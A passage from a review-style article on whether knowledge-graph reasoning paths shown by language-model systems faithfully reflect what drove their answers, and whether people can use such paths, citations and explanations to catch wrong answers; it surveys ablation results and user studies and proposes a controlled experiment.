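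| Visited but uncited entities kept, but their text and descriptions hidden | 72% | 60% | 52% | 40% |

The second and third rows are good evidence that the cited entities were necessary for many answers. Removing them cut the agent's accuracy by 40 points, while removing the same number of other entities at random raised it by eight points, perhaps by chance or because the graph had fewer distractions. All four systems show the same contrast. Of the 19 questions the agent had answered correctly, it still got six right without the cited entities and 18 after the random removal. However, it is unclear exactly what was removed at random, because the paper describes the random set as entities in some places and as pieces of text in another.

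About a third of the answers were still correct without the evidence, so it was not necessary for every answer. When rerun, the model might have found another route through the graph, guessed, or recalled something it hadn't produced when asked without the graph.

The cited entities alone were enough to roughly maintain the ordinary agent's accuracy, but not that of the stricter versions. When the graph contained only those entities, the ordinary agent got 17 questions right, down from 19, a drop no larger than the change from random removal. The stricter versions fell from 20 correct answers to 7 and from 18 to 6, far too much to attribute to chance.

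Surprisingly, the versions with stricter citation rules did worst when they had only their citations. All three versions cited about two entities per answer, so the number of citations doesn't explain the difference. Terrenzi and colleagues attribute the losses to removing the context that the agent had gathered while moving through the graph. The rules could also be responsible, because an agent that must pass a check before it answers may fail the check more often in a graph with only two entities. The researchers don't report how often agents failed the check.

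The fifth row supports their explanation. When the uncited entities were back in the graph but the agent couldn't read their text, the evidence-first version got 15 answers right instead of seven, and the visited-only version got 16 instead of six. Most of the difference came from the names of those entities and the links between them. For the Kingston question, an agent might cite Kingston and English but leave out Jamaica, which it needed to get from one to the other.

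The finding that language models ignore links came from a different task, so it may not contradict this result. In that task, GPT-3.5 had all the neighbouring titles in its prompt and only had to sort a paper into a topic. An agent that explores a graph has to follow links to find its evidence. Links may therefore matter much more for finding facts than for interpreting facts already in the prompt.

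The evidence about entities that the agent visited but didn't cite is weaker. Removing them lowered accuracy in every system, but only by one to three questions. The random removal is not a fair comparison here because it took out about two entities, while the agent had visited about ten without citing them. Hiding the uncited entities' text and descriptions lowered accuracy more in some versions, by up to five questions.

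The study also didn't rerun the system with the graph unchanged. Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, and even the random removal changed 31% of the agent's answers. Some of the smaller differences in the table may come from this variation between runs. Because every test starts a new run, the results show what the system could do with a different graph, which isn't quite the same as showing what the original run relied on.

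### How much of the argument for paths survives

The argument for showing paths assumes that the answer depends on the path (necessity) and that nothing left out of the display mattered (sufficiency). The removal of cited entities is the best support for necessity, because it compared the loss with that from a random removal of the same size and excluded questions the model could already answer. The earlier test of *Reasoning on Graphs* also supports necessity on WebQSP, where random paths made the system perform worse than no paths, though both results are averages.

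The first premise is weaker for the details of a path. A system's answer can depend on which entities are in its prompt but very little on the relation between them. The OpenBookQA results and the rewired citation networks are evidence of this, though the first comes from small models that received vectors and the second from a task that needs no chain of facts. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on a current model with written reasoning paths, which would replace language_spoken with an absurd relation and check whether the model still answers "English".

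The second premise has less support. The two stricter agents could seldom reproduce their results from their own citations, and the fact about the cheerleader that most influenced Claude never appeared in its explanations. The ordinary agent is partly an exception because its two citations were nearly enough to reproduce its results. The copied-phrase tests don't directly address either premise, but they show that a citation can change while the answer and its real source stay the same, so a developer can't use the citation alone to decide which evidence to test.

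Terrenzi and colleagues recommend that systems show the relevant part of the exploration as well as the final citations. In their study, that would mean displaying up to twelve entities instead of two. Some of those entities would appear only because a tool returned them in a list, and the log doesn't record which ones the model used.

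## Whether readers can use the paths they are shown

A reasoning path makes a system more interpretable to people only if it helps them do something, such as predict the system's answer, catch a wrong answer, or recognise when to look something up instead of trusting the system. Testing each of these requires a different experiment.

Researchers could test prediction by showing people a question and its path, changing one fact in the graph, and asking what the system will answer now. A prediction is correct if it matches the system's new answer, even if that answer is wrong. To test whether people catch errors, researchers need to include both right and wrong answers and score the two separately. Otherwise, someone who accepts every answer will do well whenever the system is usually right. To test whether people know when to distrust an answer, researchers have to offer an alternative, such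 as keeping their own answer or taking time to search, and see whether people choose it more often when the system is wrong. The user studies closest to reasoning paths all tested error detection or trust, not prediction.

### Ratings of commonsense paths

The simplest approach is to ask people what they think of a path. Raman and colleagues, who found that corrupting every link in a graph often left accuracy intact, did this with MHGRN. For 30 correctly answered questions from each of two datasets, they found the path with the highest attention weight for each answer choice. Three people rated each path from 0 to 1 on whether it made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and answer (usability).

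| Source of the paths | CommonsenseQA: readability | CommonsenseQA: usability | OpenBookQA: readability | OpenBookQA: usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| False relations chosen by the learning program | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The raters found little use for the paths from the true graph, even though the system had answered every question correctly. On CommonsenseQA, they rated the false paths slightly more usable than the true ones.

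These ratings are weak evidence, though. The raters agreed only slightly, with a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most answer choices are wrong, so collecting a path for every choice could have lowered the usability scores. One of the paper's examples has a usability rating of 2.0, which is impossible on this scale. The raters judged only how plausible the paths were, without using them for a task. The paths were chains of everyday associations that an older model picked out by attention, so the scores may not apply to factual paths in current systems.

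### Experts judging drug predictions

Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, had experts do a task with multi-hop paths. Their system, TxGNN, predicts which existing drugs might treat other diseases. It uses a graph neural network, not a language model, and represents drugs and diseases as vectors. A separate program scores how much each link in the graph matters to a prediction, and the display shows the important links as paths. One path connects amyl nitrite to a rare disorder of water balance through two genes and congestive heart failure.

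Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct. Seeing the paths raised their accuracy by 46% and their confidence by 49% compared with seeing the prediction alone. They also took longer when they saw the paths. Eleven of the 12 participants said the predictions and explanations were valuable.

This is the best evidence that paths help people, but it comes from a small pilot study, and the gain in accuracy was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). Accepting every prediction would have given 75% accuracy, so some of the gain could have come from experts accepting more predictions. The average accuracy doesn't show whether they got better at rejecting the four wrong ones.

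One of the paper's case studies shows how persuasive a path can be. TxGNN's top suggestion for Kleefstra syndrome, which impairs brain development, was the sedative zolpidem. A sedative seems like a poor choice, but the path ran through a gene linked to autism, which gave experts a reason to reconsider. There is some clinical evidence that zolpidem can temporarily stimulate underactive neurons. However, a path to a useless drug might persuade readers just as easily.

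TxGNN also did well on tests of faithfulness. Keeping only the links that the program had scored as important, about 15% of the graph, lowered the predictor's score from 0.890 to 0.886, while keeping only the other 85% lowered it to 0.628. Developers can therefore recover useful, readable paths from a system that works with vectors, which is evidence against the premise that such systems can't offer the benefits of paths. But TxGNN had no language model between the encoder and the answer, so the result may not carry over to systems like G-Retriever.

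Studies of whether readers can use the paths they are shown are rare. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) found only two earlier papers on helping people understand explanations of graph neural networks.

*Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports a larger study of a system that answers questions with a graph neural network and displays five pieces of evidence. Crowd workers judged 1,200 answers, half of them wrong. The researchers discarded cases in which workers had relied on their own knowledge or found the question unclear, which left 771. Workers correctly judged whether the answer was right in 76.1% of these cases. Their accuracy was 79% when they felt certain and 64% when they didn't, so they had some sense of when to doubt themselves. One worker caught an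 error because the evidence showed that Allison Janney had played Bonnie Plunkett, not Christy Plunkett. However, no group judged the answers without the evidence, so the study doesn't measure how much the evidence helped.

### Experts who trusted wrong answers

Even experts can be misled by a convincing display. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) studied LinkQ, which uses a language model to turn a question into a database query and shows the query as a path through the graph. They gave it to 14 practitioners and deliberately included questions the model was known to get wrong.

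Even experts in knowledge graphs tended to trust the wrong answers, especially when the drawing matched how they would have searched the graph themselves. Some made up reasons why a blatantly wrong answer might be right. Those with less experience of graphs saw little value in the drawing and preferred the chat panel. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the drawing caused the excess trust. But as in CCoR, the query produced the results, so the path was a faithful account of how the system found them, and people still missed mistakes.

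In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to design a display that would make people more critical. They first gave five graduate students a chatbot that drew on a graph of foods, chemicals and diseases and showed the retrieved triples in a table. The researchers planted errors, such as swapping the chemicals linked to more disease with those linked to less. The students tended to anchor on the chatbot's answer, trust the table too much, and struggle to follow connections across several hops.

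The redesigned system shows a summary of the evidence before the answer. Users can then trace a claim to the source text, correct the retrieved evidence and generate a new answer. Six people with food-science experience tried it, and some used their knowledge to spot gaps in the graph and a possible error in one of its facts. But they couldn't check for information that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. The path from Kingston to English has the same problem. If the graph has no triple for Jamaican Patois, a reader who has never heard of the language can't tell from the path that it is missing.

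### What explanations and citations do to trust

Larger experiments have tested written explanations and citations rather than graph paths. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult yes-or-no questions after reading a response from a fictional AI model. The researchers varied whether the response was right, whether it gave an explanation and whether it linked to sources. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the model's.

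| What came with the model's answer | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain why people agreed with wrong answers so often, even without explanations or sources.

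People opened the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. When the model was wrong, sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though fewer of those answers matched the model's.

Explanations that contradicted themselves made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. One response included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. A path whose last entity didn't match the answer could warn readers in the same way, but a consistent path to a wrong answer would not.

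The mere presence of a citation can also increase trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. They rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the links came from other people's questions, although relevant links raised trust more. These participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%). The study did not measure whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

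In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had five groups of 25 people judge an AI model's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems. The model had got half of the problems wrong. The table shows how often the groups accepted the answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
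| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In these results, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, although the paper's abstract states that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against gave the most promising result, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

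Explanations can help much more when they point out an answer's weaknesses. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with them. Unlike reasoning paths, these explanations included a warning when an answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic.

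Layout also affects how well readers catch a model's errors. *Graphionale* showed 204 people a language model's reasoning either as text or as a graph of linked claims. The graphs came from the model's own arguments, not from a knowledge graph, though many of the claims appeared as triples. On hard word problems, people who saw the graph followed wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often than those who saw text. On visual puzzles, however, they corrected fewer of the model's errors than text readers did. For both tasks, satisfaction ratings were higher for the format that worked less well, so a developer who asks users which display they prefer could choose the worse one.

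### Checking a claim and understanding a model

The evidence for and against paths is easier to reconcile if we distinguish using them to check whether an answer is true from using them to understand why the model gave it.

A reader can use a path to check an answer even if the model ignored the path, as long as the path supports the answer and its facts are true. The main risk is that the reader skips the check because the path looks convincing, as most people did with citations.

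Readers need a faithful path to understand the model, even if that path doesn't support the answer. If the model really took "English" from the Bob Marley path, a developer who sees that path can predict that the model may give a wrong answer for a Brazilian city whose best-known singer sang in English.

People can't easily tell whether an explanation has helped them understand a model. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the fact, but for only 56.5% of the original model's reasoning. If a survey asks users whether paths help them understand a system, they could therefore give higher ratings to persuasive writing.

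### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compared visible paths with hidden graph context in a graph-augmented language model. TxGNN's pilot came closest, but it did not use a language model. In *XGraphRAG* (2025), 14 engineers and experts tested a tool for inspecting such systems, but the simpler comparison tool also displayed the graph.

A direct test would start with a set of right and wrong answers from one system. Researchers would first remove and alter the paths to find answers that really depended on them. They would then randomly assign people to see one of three displays:

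- The answer alone, with the graph context hidden.
- The answer and the path that the model used.
- The answer and a decoy, meaning another grounded path to the same answer that the model never received.

A fourth group could see an explanation recovered from a system that passes vectors, for questions on which both systems gave the same answer. Participants in every group would judge whether each answer was right, decide whether to spend time looking it up, and predict how the system would answer after a specific change to the graph.

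To reliably detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that people accept, the study would need roughly 390 independent judgements of wrong answers for each display, and more if each person judged several.

Comparing decoys with real paths would help distinguish using a path to check an answer from using it to understand the model. If the decoys helped people catch errors just as well as the real paths did, faithfulness would matter little for checking answers. If only the real paths helped people predict the effects of changes to the graph, that would be evidence that readers had learned something about the model.
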